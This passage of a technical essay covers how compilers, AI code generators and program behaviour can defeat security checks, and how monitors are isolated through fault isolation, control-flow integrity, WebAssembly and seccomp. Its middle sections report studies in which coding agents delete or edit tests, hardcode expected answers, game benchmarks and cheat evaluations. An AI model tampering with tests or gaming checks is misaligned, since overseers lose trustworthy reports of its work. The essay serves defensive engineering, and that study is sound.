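Earlier versions of C++ let the compiler delete the test and its message, because an undefined read follows whenever `i` is out of range. Herring notes that compilers did not do this in his similar example with a null pointer, although the standard allowed it.

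An observable checkpoint divides a run into parts that Herring calls epochs. If an epoch ends without undefined behaviour, the compiled program must produce that epoch's observable behaviour, whatever happens later. A programmer can set a checkpoint by calling `std::observable_checkpoint()`, which the draft standard defines under *Undefined behavior*. The standard library's own output functions set one when they deliver data for writing to a file, and the compiler adds them between contract assertions. A checkpoint needs no machine instructions. The optimiser treats the call as a point where the program might end, so it cannot use later undefined behaviour to delete earlier output.

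A checkpoint preserves the message but does not prevent the bad read. A check that stops the program does not need a checkpoint, because no undefined behaviour follows a failure. Checkpoints are therefore most useful for checks that log a violation and continue, such as contract assertions with the *observe* semantics. They do not protect a counter in ordinary memory, because changing the counter is not observable behaviour. Undefined behaviour in a later epoch can overwrite a log file, so Herring suggests sending messages to a separate logging process.

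The wording also has a gap. C++ creates some objects implicitly, but only if doing so gives the program defined behaviour. *Undefined behavior from implicit object creation ignores observable checkpoints* (Schultke, 2025) gives an example of a program that declares an array of bytes, prints a message, and then does something undefined. No choice of objects can give this program defined behaviour, so the declaration itself counts as undefined. Because the declaration comes before the checkpoint, the checkpoint no longer protects the message. The issue was still open in November 2025.

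The gcc compiler already has the function. Its developers added it in October 2025 but left the bug report open while they discussed whether a later stage of compilation also needed changes (Jelinek, 2025, *C++26 P1494R5/P3641R0*). The change went into the gcc 16 series, whose first stable release was gcc 16.1 (Linuxiac, *GCC 16.1 Released as First GCC 16 Series Release with C++20 Default*).

The standard itself has taken longer. *C++26 is done!* (Sutter, 2026) reports that the committee finished its technical work in March 2026, but *N5047 Editors’ Report* (Köppe, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) says the text for the final ballot was still incomplete in May. The British standards body, BSI, lists a draft dated 31 July in its catalogue as *BS ISO/IEC 14882 Programming languages — C++* (2026). *C++26 faces mutiny as its creator attacks new security rules* (Farrell) says a dispute over contracts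 may delay publication further.

### Optimisations that barriers prevent

A barrier can also block harmless optimisations. An older method by Vu and colleagues turned every observed value into an artificial input/output event, and the compiler had to keep all these events in order. Opaque observations let the compiler rearrange the code around them, so the smart-card programs and one loop of masking operations ran 1.04 to 1.79 times as fast as with the older method. Empty inline assembly usually produced the same machine code as the built-ins, but in one program it stopped LLVM from unrolling a loop, and the version with built-ins ran 40 percent faster.

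A barrier's overhead depends on how much it hides from the optimiser. A barrier around one value adds less overhead than one that covers all memory. A check that a prover has shown to be dead needs no barrier.

A checkpoint restricts the compiler less than a check that stops the program. The compiler may still assume that the code after a checkpoint has no undefined behaviour, and remove later tests on that basis. This is good for speed, but it means that generated code can still lose a later check. The C++ committee's library group accepted automatic checkpoints for library output. Herring argues that output usually takes far longer than anything the optimiser could save. The language group considered treating volatile accesses as checkpoints too, but did not reach agreement.

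### Proving the compiler or checking its output

A proof that every compiler transformation preserves a security property, for every source program, would make barriers unnecessary for that property. Namjoshi and Tabajara consider such a proof feasible for a compact compiler designed for formal verification, such as CompCert, but not for gcc or LLVM, which have millions of lines of code.

Translation validation is less ambitious. It checks the result of each compilation separately. In Namjoshi and Tabajara's version, the compiler produces a witness, a formula that relates the states of the compiled program to the states of the source, and an independent tool checks it. They illustrate this with constant folding, in which the compiler replaces a calculation with its known result:

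```
      source                    compiled
L1    x := secret input         x := secret input
L2    y := 42                   y := 42
L3    z := y - 41               z := 1
L4    x := x * (z - 1)          x := 0
L5    end                       end
```

The attacker sees the program's final memory, so the program is secure if any two runs end with the same memory, whatever the secrets were. To compare runs, the checker uses an automaton that reads two of them side by side and accepts them if their final memories differ. The checker combines this automaton with two copies of the source program, and again with two copies of the compiled program.

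The witness relates a state of the compiled pair to a state of the source pair if three conditions hold:

- The automaton is in the same state in both.
- Each compiled run is at the same line as its source run, and its variables have the same values.
- The constants that the compiler relied on are correct, so y = 42 at L3, z = 1 at L4 and x = 0 at L5.

The checker first confirms that the starting states are related. It then confirms that every step of the compiled program has a matching source step that takes the same input and leads to a related state. At L3, the compiled program sets z to 1 and the source sets it to y − 41, which is also 1 because the witness gives y = 42. At L4, the compiled program sets x to 0 and the source sets it to x · (1 − 1), which is also 0. Finally, the checker confirms that whenever the compiled pair reaches an accepting state of the automaton, the source pair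 does too. Any leak in the compiled program would therefore also be a leak in the source, and the source has none.

If the compiler instead deleted L4 because nothing reads x afterwards, the secret would stay in x, and two compiled runs with different secrets would end with different memories. No two source runs do that, so no valid witness would exist and the check would fail.

An SMT solver can check these conditions. Neither the compiler nor the code that generates the witness has to be correct, because a faulty witness fails the check. The trusted computing base still contains the checker, the solver, and the model of what an attacker can observe. Namjoshi and Tabajara work through small examples of common optimisations and expect compiler writers to add the code that generates witnesses. The relation between the original and optimised programs becomes difficult to write down if the compiler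 swaps two instructions and the attacker can see the effects of both.

Lim and colleagues' detector checks individual compilations without a witness. Let E be the condition under which the program reaches a guarded action before optimisation, and E′ the condition afterwards. The solver tests whether

(E ⇒ E′) ∧ (E′ ⇒ E)

always holds. If some input satisfies E′ but not E, the optimised program performs an action that the original would have stopped. The detector examines one function at a time, and Lim and colleagues limited it to actions that the program can reach by at most 10 paths.

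### Confirming that a check is in the final binary

An engineer can inspect the compiled program directly, whichever technique protected the check. On an x86 processor, check A might look like this:

```
cmp    eax, 5999999             ; compare the slot number with the limit
ja     fail                     ; jump to the failing branch if it is above
movzx  ecx, byte ptr [rbx+rax]  ; read the pixel
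```

One branch checks both the lower and upper limits, because `ja` treats a negative number as a very large positive one. The following procedure applies to any check with a branch.

1. Build the program exactly as for release and inspect the linked file. Some optimisations happen only when the linker joins the parts. Record a cryptographic hash of the file, so that others can confirm that the server runs the same one.
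2. Find every instruction that performs the guarded action, such as every read from the photograph or every call that opens a file for writing. Start from the action, because inlining and loop unrolling can produce several copies of it and only some may have a check. Markers that the compiler carries through to the binary help here. Ordinary debugging information may be wrong after optimisation, which is why Vu and colleagues inspected parts of their own output by hand.
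3. Follow every path backwards from each copy of the action. Each path must pass through a test that rules out the forbidden case, and the failing side of the test must not lead back to the action. The test may be some distance away, for example in front of a loop. For sandboxed code, a binary verifier can do this automatically.
4. Confirm that the test uses the right values. The limit must be the array's real length, and the action must use the same copy of the slot number or file name that the program tested. If the program reads the value from shared memory again after the test, the check has not survived.
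5. If a path has no test, look for a proof that satisfies the removal rule. Without one, treat the check as lost.
6. Make the check fail. Run the release binary in a debugger, pause it just before the comparison, change the slot number to 6,000,000 and let it continue. It must take the failing branch. For check C, supply a file name that leads outside `/thumbs` and confirm that no file appears there.
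7. Repeat the inspection whenever the generator rewrites the code or someone changes the compiler, its version or its options.

To confirm that the compiler kept an erasure, the engineer can pause the program when `encrypt_photo` returns and read the 32 bytes where the key was, since an erasure has no branch to look for in the compiled code. The compiler may have left copies of the key in registers or elsewhere on the stack, so the engineer also has to trace every instruction that copies it.

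## Checks weakened by the program or by the AI that writes it

Finding check A in the finished binary shows only that the compiler kept it in that build. A check can still become useless in three ways that no rule for compilers prevents:

- A rewrite of the source code drops the check.
- The program changes the state on which the check relies.
- The program passes the check without meeting the specification.

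Most measurements of these failures concern tests that run before release, not monitors in production. Tests and monitors both accept or reject a program by a fixed condition, so the results show how generators treat such a condition, but the failure rates may differ for monitors.

### Checks lost in a rewrite

Suppose the website's engineers ask the generator to make the thumbnail function faster. The new version copies the same pixels but omits check A. The engineers' test photographs are all intact, so every thumbnail comes out as before, and nobody notices the missing check until a user uploads a damaged file.

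A compiler has to follow the as-if rule when it deletes a check, but a language model does not have to follow it when it rewrites a program. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a C function that adds one to an integer. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all translated it into the same Python function. The C and Python versions differ when the input is the largest integer the C type can hold, because overflow is undefined in C and Python integers have no upper limit.

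*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) argues that AI agents also tend to remove checks that look redundant but guard against rare, undocumented errors. If the generator starts again from the specification, it has no old checks to keep, and *Disposable Implementations* (2026) points out that the new version is not meant to copy the old one. A check that an engineer added by hand, and that the specification does not mention, will reappear only by chance.

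In two experiments, GPT-4o revised small programs for ten rounds with nobody correcting the results. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, counted the vulnerabilities in the revised programs. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, counted the runs that ended with more vulnerabilities than they began with.

| What the prompts asked for | Vulnerabilities (Shukla and colleagues) | Runs that got worse (Chen and colleagues) |
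|---|---|---|
| new features | 158 | 52.8% |
| better performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| unspecified improvement | 67 | 44.5% |
| better security | 38 | 28.6% |

Requests for speed made code less secure in both experiments, though requests for new features did more harm. In one of Shukla and colleagues' cases, the first request for speed removed the bounds checking from a memory function. However, the table covers vulnerabilities of every kind, and GPT-4o is an old model. When Chen and colleagues tested three other models and counted only severe vulnerabilities, the code became less secure in 10.5 percent of runs with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 percent with DeepSeek-V3.

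Those counts come from a static scanner, which looks for known patterns of faulty code and can miss the deletion of a check. In one case, a model asked to "simplify the code" deleted the function that validated user input before a database query. Two scanners reported nothing new, because the remaining code matched none of their patterns.

Current models still alter checks. Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *REFINE*, had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 tidy 450 Java files. The models removed 68 to 73 percent of the quality problems an automatic tool had detected, but they also changed some calls that make a program or test fail. Waseem and colleagues compared the text of the files without running them, so some of these changes may have been harmless.

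Other results are more reassuring. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) gave two current models a constraint, made an unrelated request, and checked whether the constraint survived. It did in all 15 trials that could be judged, and in all 8 when the second request was to restructure the work. These results rule out only frequent losses, since a model that dropped constraints 18 percent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of keeping them in all 15 trials. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) studied repeated rewriting for readability and found that 98.2 percent of 59,489 unit tests passed. The failures were typically in edge cases such as empty input, which checks exist to catch.

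In real projects, agents may weaken existing tests less often than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that changes made with an agent's help more often add tests, while changes made by people alone more often modify or delete existing ones.

When a check disappears, the existing tests may not reveal it. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 changes by five coding agents and found that existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0 percent in Python. Losses can also accumulate when agents build on their own earlier changes. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), agents did this, and in 68 percent of the later tasks the starting code already failed tests from earlier tasks.

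### Checks whose state the program changes

Suppose a monitor allows one file per photograph and keeps its count in a variable inside the program. The generated function saves a thumbnail, hits an error, and restarts after setting all the program's variables to zero, including the count. The monitor still runs its check correctly, but it uses the wrong count and allows a second file.

The closest measurements concern test files that an agent can edit. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents programming problems in a folder that also held the tests. On 145 clearly stated problems, Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, deleted test files in 3.4 percent of cases and modified them in 0.7 percent. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did neither. Gemini's solutions were correct whenever it deleted the tests, so it gained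 nothing from the deletions. Gabor and colleagues think its training had taught it to clean up test files it had created itself.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found in *ImpossibleBench* that models can raise their scores by editing tests. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions. In one set of tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79 percent of passes by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. Making the tests read-only stopped these edits but not the other ways of passing.

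### Programs that pass the check but break the specification

The grey rectangle that passes check B could have an innocent cause. The generator may have written a fallback that returns one whenever the function cannot read a photograph. If the function cannot read one common image format, thousands of customers will receive grey thumbnails, and check B will accept them all.

Zhong and colleagues measured how often models pass a test by violating the specification. On tasks taken from large software projects, GPT-5 did so 76 percent of the time when one test was wrong, and 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong test, it did so 2.9 percent of the time. No program could pass all the tests in these tasks and follow the specification, so the rates do not predict behaviour in ordinary work.

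The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On the short problems with contradictory tests, a prompt telling the model to stop and explain any faulty test cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 percent, but o3's only from above 85 to 33 percent. On the larger tasks, an option to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

Coding agents gamed tests less often on problems that had an honest solution. On Gabor and colleagues' 145 clear problems, Codex wrote expected answers into its program in 0.7 percent of cases, Claude Code in 2.1 percent and Gemini CLI in none. On nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, Codex did so on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Newer Anthropic reasoning models gamed the tests less, although they may now game tests on problems harder than those in the benchmark.

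*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares the share of visible tests that a program passes with the share of hidden tests it passes. The visible tests cover one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combine features as a user would. Programs written by Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode (run with several models) passed nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

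Gaming can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools, but notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence the rate.

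A program can also pass a formal verifier while bypassing the protection its developers wanted. *Heimdall* had language models translate eBPF programs into Rust, using a library whose typed interface prevents certain memory errors. Every model wrote programs that passed the kernel's verifier but bypassed the typed interface.

### Error and intent

The grey thumbnails could come from a clumsy fallback or from a generator that had found the easiest way to pass check B. The finished program often looks the same either way. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap they report "reward hacking", but it includes both programs built to defeat the tests and programs whose features fail to work together.

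*ImpossibleBench* separates errors from gaming better, because the models it tested broke explicit instructions. Even so, Zhong and colleagues describe a model that justified a forbidden result as backward compatibility, and they could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, used as judges, recognised 86 to 89 percent of the violations in short problems but only 42 to 65 percent in the larger tasks. Safeguards that depend on recognising intent would therefore miss many cases. The rules below work for both errors and gaming.

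### Four rules for owning a check

Someone other than the generator should own the check and be able to write it, change it or switch it off without involving the generator. If one generator writes both the function and the check, a single misunderstanding can affect both. For example, a generator that reads "150 by 100" as height by width will make portrait thumbnails, and they will pass its own check B.

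Generators also write many tests that can hardly fail. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, classified 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2 percent had a weak pass condition or no explicit one. The classification relied on syntax, so it may have missed some unusual but effective conditions. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents are also more likely to add mocks, which stand in for real components, so a test may pass without running the component it is meant to test. The generator needs the specification, but the checks can be hidden from it. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests brought violations close to zero but also led to fewer correct solutions on the original tasks.

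A check should get its inputs by direct observation, never from the program's report. For check B, the requested size should come from the customer's request as the web server received it, and the actual size from measuring the finished file. Hu and colleagues give an example in which an operating system requests a write to block 100 of a disk, but a generated driver proposes writing to block 200. Their mediator, trusted code that alone can perform effects, holds the original request and can detect the mismatch. If it relied on the driver to report the requested block, it might compare 200 with 200. The file counter should likewise count the files actually written and keep its total where the program cannot reset it.

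The build should insert the check every time it runs, because a regenerated program contains nothing that engineers added to the previous version. A written instruction to keep check A may not be enough. According to *ContextCov* (2026), agents break project rules because they overlook them or because they prioritize finishing the task or matching nearby code. The paper proposes turning such rules into executable checks. For the thumbnail function, the build can compile array accesses with check A and route every file write through check C, whatever code the generator has written.

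Finally, a lost check should block the release, because neither tests nor scanners reliably reveal the loss. Chen and colleagues built a gate that does this for GPT-5-Nano. It identifies the security-critical parts of a program by their names and by tracing user input to sensitive operations, then rejects any revision that loses one. Weaknesses that the scanner misses increased in 12.5 percent of runs without a gate and 2.1 percent of runs with the full system. A gate that relied on the scanner alone did no better than no gate, as these weaknesses increased in 20.8 percent of its runs. Another language model judged the weaknesses, so the figures are approximate. The full system also completed only 77 percent of the requested revisions, while all were completed when nothing was blocked.

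A gate that looks only for a function's name would accept an empty function with that name. The release process should therefore also test each check with an input it must reject. Engineers can still retire a check under the removal rule.

### If the generator is honest

These rules are useful even when the developer trusts the generator, because an honest generator can still do damage by following bad instructions. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex CLI rewrote working code in 20 of 80 runs to match an outdated instruction file, and the original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never did this. One added sentence stopped Codex CLI from doing it, but someone had to foresee the conflict to write it.

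An honest report may also be out of date. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests agents in projects that change while they work. All 17 systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored zero on tasks that required them to notice their evidence was outdated and gather new evidence. A check that observes the current state directly does not depend on the agent noticing that the project has changed.

The objection is right that a good generator still matters. Dantas and colleagues cite a single study of tool-using agents in which blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions left fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Check B likewise cannot make a thumbnail of the right size. If the engineers trust their generator enough to relax some rules, check B is a better place to start than check C, which guards against irreversible damage.

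## Where the monitor runs and how it is isolated

If a monitor keeps its file counter in the thumbnail function's memory, one stray write can reset it. Engineers can prevent this by moving the monitor into a protected part of the same process, another process, the kernel, or the layer below the kernel. The further the monitor is from the program, the less of the program's activity it can usually observe. Check A has to run at every array access, and those accesses happen entirely inside the program, but Check C can run outside because it is needed only when the program asks the operating system to open a file.

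### Checks inserted into the program

An inline reference monitor is a set of checks that a tool inserts into the program's own code. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) compares it with a monitor in a separate address space, a range of memory that the program cannot reach. The separate monitor slows the program because the processor must switch address spaces at every event the monitor checks. It also detects only events that cause a switch, mainly system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. It can therefore miss violations of a rule about how a helper application uses a web browser's resources, since that use may involve no system call.

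Erlingsson and Schneider's tool, SASI, enforces rules written as security automata. It places a copy of the automaton before every instruction of the compiled program and then simplifies each copy. Under the rule "send no message after reading a file", an addition instruction can neither read a file nor send a message, so SASI removes its copy. It keeps a state change at each file read and a test at each send. A wider analysis could remove more code, but they left it out because it would have enlarged the trusted computing base.

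The inserted code works only if the program cannot change the automaton's state, get around the checks, modify its own code or load new code. On x86 processors, SASI therefore also checks the target of every write, jump, call and return. Erlingsson and Schneider argue by contradiction that these checks are enough. Suppose some instruction is the first to subvert the monitor. It must be a write or a transfer of control, so a check runs directly before it. No earlier instruction has subverted the monitor, so that check runs correctly and would have stopped the instruction.

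SASI also has a version for Java bytecode, where the language's type rules provide much of this isolation. The program cannot refer to the inserted variables or jump into the middle of a check. Java bytecode also keeps the names of classes and methods, so a rule can refer directly to an event such as reading from a file. In x86 code, a rule writer may have to reconstruct such an event from a series of machine instructions. The Java version still has to forbid features that would let a program bypass the checks, such as loading new classes during a run.

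The x86 version skips some checks because code compiled by gcc always keeps a particular register pointing into the stack. This saves time but adds an assumption about gcc to the trusted computing base, a trade-off Erlingsson and Schneider call questionable. The assumption fails for generated code if the generator can include assembly instructions that change the register.

### Control-flow integrity

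A program that can jump past a check has not been checked. Suppose a tool inserts a check before a write:

```
0x1000   compare the address with the limits
0x1008   stop if it is outside them
0x1010   write to the address
```

Most jumps have a fixed destination, which a tool can inspect before the program runs. A computed jump takes its destination from a register or memory, as when a function returns to its caller. If a stray write changes a stored destination to 0x1010, the program jumps to that address and performs the write without the comparison.

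On x86 processors, a jump can execute an instruction that nobody wrote, because instructions vary in length and the processor starts decoding wherever the jump lands. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of the five bytes `25 CD 80 00 00`, which encode a harmless logical operation. The second and third bytes, `CD 80`, encode a Linux system call. A program that jumps to the second byte makes that call, although a search through its instructions would not find one.

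Control-flow integrity prevents both kinds of jump. A tool works out in advance where each computed jump may go, and the program may jump only to those destinations. In Abadi and colleagues' basic scheme, the tool places a label at each permitted destination and a check before each computed jump. The check reads the bytes at the destination and lets the jump proceed only if it finds the right label. The scheme assumes an attacker who can change all of the program's data memory at any time. The checks still work against such an attacker if the program cannot write to its own code or execute its data.

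Labels can be too permissive. If a program calls a sorting function from two places, both return points carry the same label, so a corrupted return address could make the first call return to where the second should. A shadow stack, which is a protected second copy of the return addresses, prevents this. Control-flow integrity also does not prevent misuse of permitted paths. For example, a program that misparses a file name may launch a dangerous program through a call that the rules allow. The compiler can also undermine the check by reading a jump's destination twice, as WarpAttack showed.

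### Checks in an interpreter

An interpreter carries out a program's steps itself, so it can check each one first and the program never runs directly on the processor. Some interpreters do this for machine code. *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Tan, 2017) reports that existing systems of this kind put the whole interpreting engine in the trusted computing base. If a tool instead inserts checks into the program, a small separate verifier can inspect the modified program, so nobody has to trust the tool.

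*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) runs Python programs written by language models. It parses each program into a syntax tree, a hierarchy of the program's statements and expressions, and checks the tree against the operator's list of allowed language features, functions and packages. If the tree passes, STELP walks through it and executes one statement at a time on the ordinary Python interpreter. Calls to outside tools, such as a database, go through a separate proxy with a time limit.

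This gives STELP more information about the program's meaning than any monitor of machine code has. It can distinguish a call to `save` from a call to `delete` and measure how deeply loops are nested. For the thumbnail website, an operator could remove Python's `open` from the list and offer only a `save_thumbnail` function that performs check C.

Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 164 harmless programs and 470 variants into which a language model had inserted one of 12 kinds of weakness, such as infinite loops or attempts to open a password file. STELP blocked every unsafe program and ran 98.1 percent of the harmless ones. CodeShield, a static scanner from Meta, blocked 68 percent of the unsafe programs and allowed 93 percent of the harmless ones. The comparison favours STELP because Shinde and colleagues wrote its permission list by hand to allow only what the benchmark's harmless programs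 needed. The inserted weaknesses were also standard ones, whereas an adversarial generator would try to escape STELP itself.

STELP doesn't recognise all unsafe code in advance. It uses the syntax tree to reject obvious infinite loops, but relies on the overall time limit to stop some other infinite loops and deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. It can also block a program too late. In one of Shinde and colleagues' examples, a program searches Wikipedia, adds the result to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP stops the program at the forbidden line, after the database has changed.

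The operator has to trust STELP, the Python interpreter and every permitted function. It is hard to list everything a program can reach, because each Python object refers to its class and, through it, to much of the rest of the system. A program with unrestricted access to object attributes can therefore reach functions that are not on the permitted list. Shinde and colleagues recommend combining STELP with other defences, and running the interpreter in an isolated process would limit the damage if a program reached such a function.

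### Software fault isolation

Machine code can run in the same process as the monitor, at nearly full speed, if it cannot reach the monitor's memory. Software fault isolation (SFI) gives untrusted code its own memory region and inserts instructions that keep the code's memory accesses and jumps inside it. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) proposed SFI for modules that call each other so often that switching between address spaces would take too long.

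Suppose the website's server gives the thumbnail function a region of 4 GiB, or 2³² bytes, starting at address 0x700000000. Before each access, the inserted code keeps the low 32 bits of the pointer and adds the region's base:

```
pointer from the function      0x0000000912345678
keep the low 32 bits           0x0000000012345678
add the base of the region     0x0000000712345678
```

The low 32 bits form a number between 0 and 2³² − 1, so the result lies in the region for any pointer. A pointer already in the region is unchanged because the base ends in 32 zero bits. This technique, called address masking, is usually faster than comparing the pointer with two limits because it needs no branch.

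Masking redirects a bad access without stopping or reporting it. A write aimed at the monitor's counter lands somewhere in the function's own memory, perhaps in a photograph. Tan considers masking harmless to correct programs but notes that the engineers lose information about which instruction was at fault. Masking also does not replace check A, because slot 6,000,000 of the photograph is probably still in the region. The function can therefore read past the end of the array and put unrelated data in the thumbnail.

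An access of several bytes that starts just before the end of the region could extend past it. SFI systems therefore place guard zones on both sides of the region. These are ranges of addresses with no memory behind them, and the processor stops the program if it tries to access them. Google's Native Client, which ran untrusted machine code in the Chrome browser, put 40 GB of guard zone on each side of a 4 GB region on 64-bit x86 processors.

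Guard zones can also replace masks inside a loop. Suppose the thumbnail function advances its pointer by 20 bytes after each read. One mask before the loop puts the pointer in the region. If a read succeeds, the pointer is still in the region, because a read from a guard zone would have stopped the program. Adding 20 can then move it at most 20 bytes past the end, which is still in the guard zone. By induction, no read in the loop can get beyond the guard zones, however long the array is. The removal rule permits this because the processor and the remaining mask guarantee the fact that the removal depends on. The argument fails if the program can jump into the middle of the loop with a different pointer.

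SFI therefore needs to restrict jumps as well. Keeping them inside the code region is not enough, since a jump could land between a mask and its write. Tan describes two ways around this:

- **Aligned chunks.** The tool divides the code into chunks of, say, 16 bytes and puts each mask in the same chunk as the access it protects. It then clears the last four bits of every computed destination, so a jump can land only at the start of a chunk.
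- **A reserved register.** Every access goes through a register that only the inserted code may change. The register always holds an address in the region, so a jump past the mask leads to an access at the wrong place but never outside the region.

Many SFI systems restrict only writes, because programs read memory much more often than they write to it and checking every read takes time. This prevents the program from changing the monitor's state but still lets it read any secrets in the process. A thumbnail function that shares a process with the server could read other customers' photographs or the key that encrypts them. An operator who does not trust the generator should restrict reads too, or keep secrets out of the process.

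A function confined in this way cannot save a file by itself. SFI systems typically forbid direct system calls and instead let the untrusted code jump to a short list of addresses in a trusted runtime. This runtime is the natural place for check C. It must also examine requests to change memory permissions, because the guard zones protect nothing if the program can turn them into ordinary memory.

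### WebAssembly

WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, has since replaced Native Client as the usual way to run untrusted compiled code in browsers. Outside web pages, the RLBox tool compiles risky libraries to WebAssembly and runs them in the same address space as the main program, as *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) describes. This arrangement would also suit an AI-generated function running inside a trusted server.

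A standard WebAssembly program refers to memory by a 32-bit index rather than an ordinary pointer, and each load or store can add a fixed offset of up to 32 bits. The compiler on the host machine adds the base address of the program's memory. The index and offset are each below 2³², so their sum is below 2³³, or 8 GiB. A host can therefore reserve 8 GiB of addresses, map only the part that the program has requested, and leave the rest as guard pages. The processor then raises an error on any access beyond the program's memory, without a comparison in the code. Reserving the addresses uses almost no physical memory. The 64-bit version of WebAssembly would require an impossibly large guard range, so hosts generally need explicit comparisons there.

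A WebAssembly program can jump only to the boundaries of its own blocks and loops, and it makes computed calls through a table whose entries the host checks. Return addresses are outside the memory that the program can write. But all its arrays share that memory, so a faulty function can still overwrite one array by writing past the end of another. Check A is therefore still useful inside the program, even though the WebAssembly boundary protects everything outside it.

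### A separate verifier for the machine code

These guarantees hold only if the compiler inserts the right instructions. In 2023, the developers of Wasmtime, a program that compiles and runs WebAssembly, fixed a compiler bug (CVE-2023-26489) that let a program access memory outside its own. The bug affected array indexes that the program had multiplied by a small power of two.

Suppose a program reads entry x of an array whose entries take 8 bytes each. WebAssembly calculates 8x in 32 bits and discards any overflow. Wasmtime's compiler saved an instruction by having the x86 processor do the multiplication as part of the memory access, which uses 64 bits. For x = 2³⁰, the product is 2³³, which becomes 0 in 32 bits, so the program should have read the start of its memory. The compiled code instead read 8 GiB past that point, outside the reserved range, where the host might keep another program's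 data.

The WebAssembly program was valid, so inspecting it before compilation could not have revealed the problem. A separate verifier checks the compiled machine code and accepts it only if every access has a suitable guard. It would have rejected this code if it had required each index to be below 2³² after any multiplication. A compiler mistake that breaks the boundary then makes the program fail to load.

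The verifier can be much smaller than the compiler. Tan reports that Native Client's first x86 verifier had about 600 lines of C, whereas the code it checked came from a modified compiler, assembler and linker. The verifier checks jumps with fixed destinations directly and confirms that each computed jump has a run-time check. As with proof-carrying code, the generator could produce the protected machine code.

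The verifier can also contain mistakes. In a public contest run by Google, a security researcher found that Native Client's verifier accepted certain prefixes before short jump instructions, a flaw that could let an attacker run any code. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) addresses this risk for a newer system, Lightweight Fault Isolation, whose verifier accepts only a fixed list of instructions for ARM processors.

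A verifier that checks only memory boundaries can miss compiler errors. Erlingsson and Schneider found a bug in MiSFIT, an SFI tool that saved a register on the stack before each masked write and restored it afterwards. If the write overwrote the saved value, the program continued with the wrong value in the register. The write stayed in the permitted region, so such a verifier would have accepted the code.

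### Memory protection keys

Some processors can enforce a boundary inside a process without a guard at every access. On x86 processors with memory protection keys, the operating system marks each page of memory with one of 16 keys, and a processor register records which keys the current thread may use for reading and writing. If the monitor's pages carry a key that is switched off while the generated function runs, the processor blocks any access to them.

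Changing that register takes a single instruction and no system call, so entering and leaving the monitor is fast. But the function can use the same instruction to unlock the monitor. The operator has to make sure that the function's code doesn't contain this instruction, even in bytes that span two adjacent instructions, and that the function cannot jump to the monitor's copy of it. The function may also be able to bypass the keys through the kernel. On Linux, a process can write to its own memory through a special file, and the kernel does not apply the keys to such writes, so a system-call filter has to block access to that file.

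ARM processors have offered a similar feature, memory domains, and Tan describes a system called ARMlock that uses them for isolation. Only the kernel can change the register that controls access to the domains, so the program cannot give itself access to the monitor's memory, but each legitimate switch has to go through the kernel.

### Separate processes and system-call filters

A monitor in its own process has stronger protection, because the processor and the kernel keep its memory separate from the program's. It cannot observe accesses to the thumbnail function's arrays, so it cannot perform check A, but it can perform check B by measuring the finished file. Separate processes also reduce the risk from attacks in which a processor briefly executes instructions past a check and leaves traces of secret data.

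The generated program can still reach the outside world through system calls, so something has to restrict them. On Linux, seccomp runs a small filter in the kernel before each system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments and can allow the call, refuse it or stop the program. The thumbnail function needs no network connection, so a filter can refuse every call that would open one.

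A seccomp filter cannot perform check C. When a program opens a file, it passes a pointer to the file name. The filter receives the pointer but cannot read the memory it points to, so it cannot reliably distinguish `/thumbs/42.jpg` from a file of passwords.

Linux can instead pass the decision to a supervisor, a separate process with more privileges. The kernel suspends the call, and the supervisor reads the file name from the program's memory. It can then tell the kernel to continue the call. This looks like a good way to implement check C, but it is unsafe if another thread can change the name:

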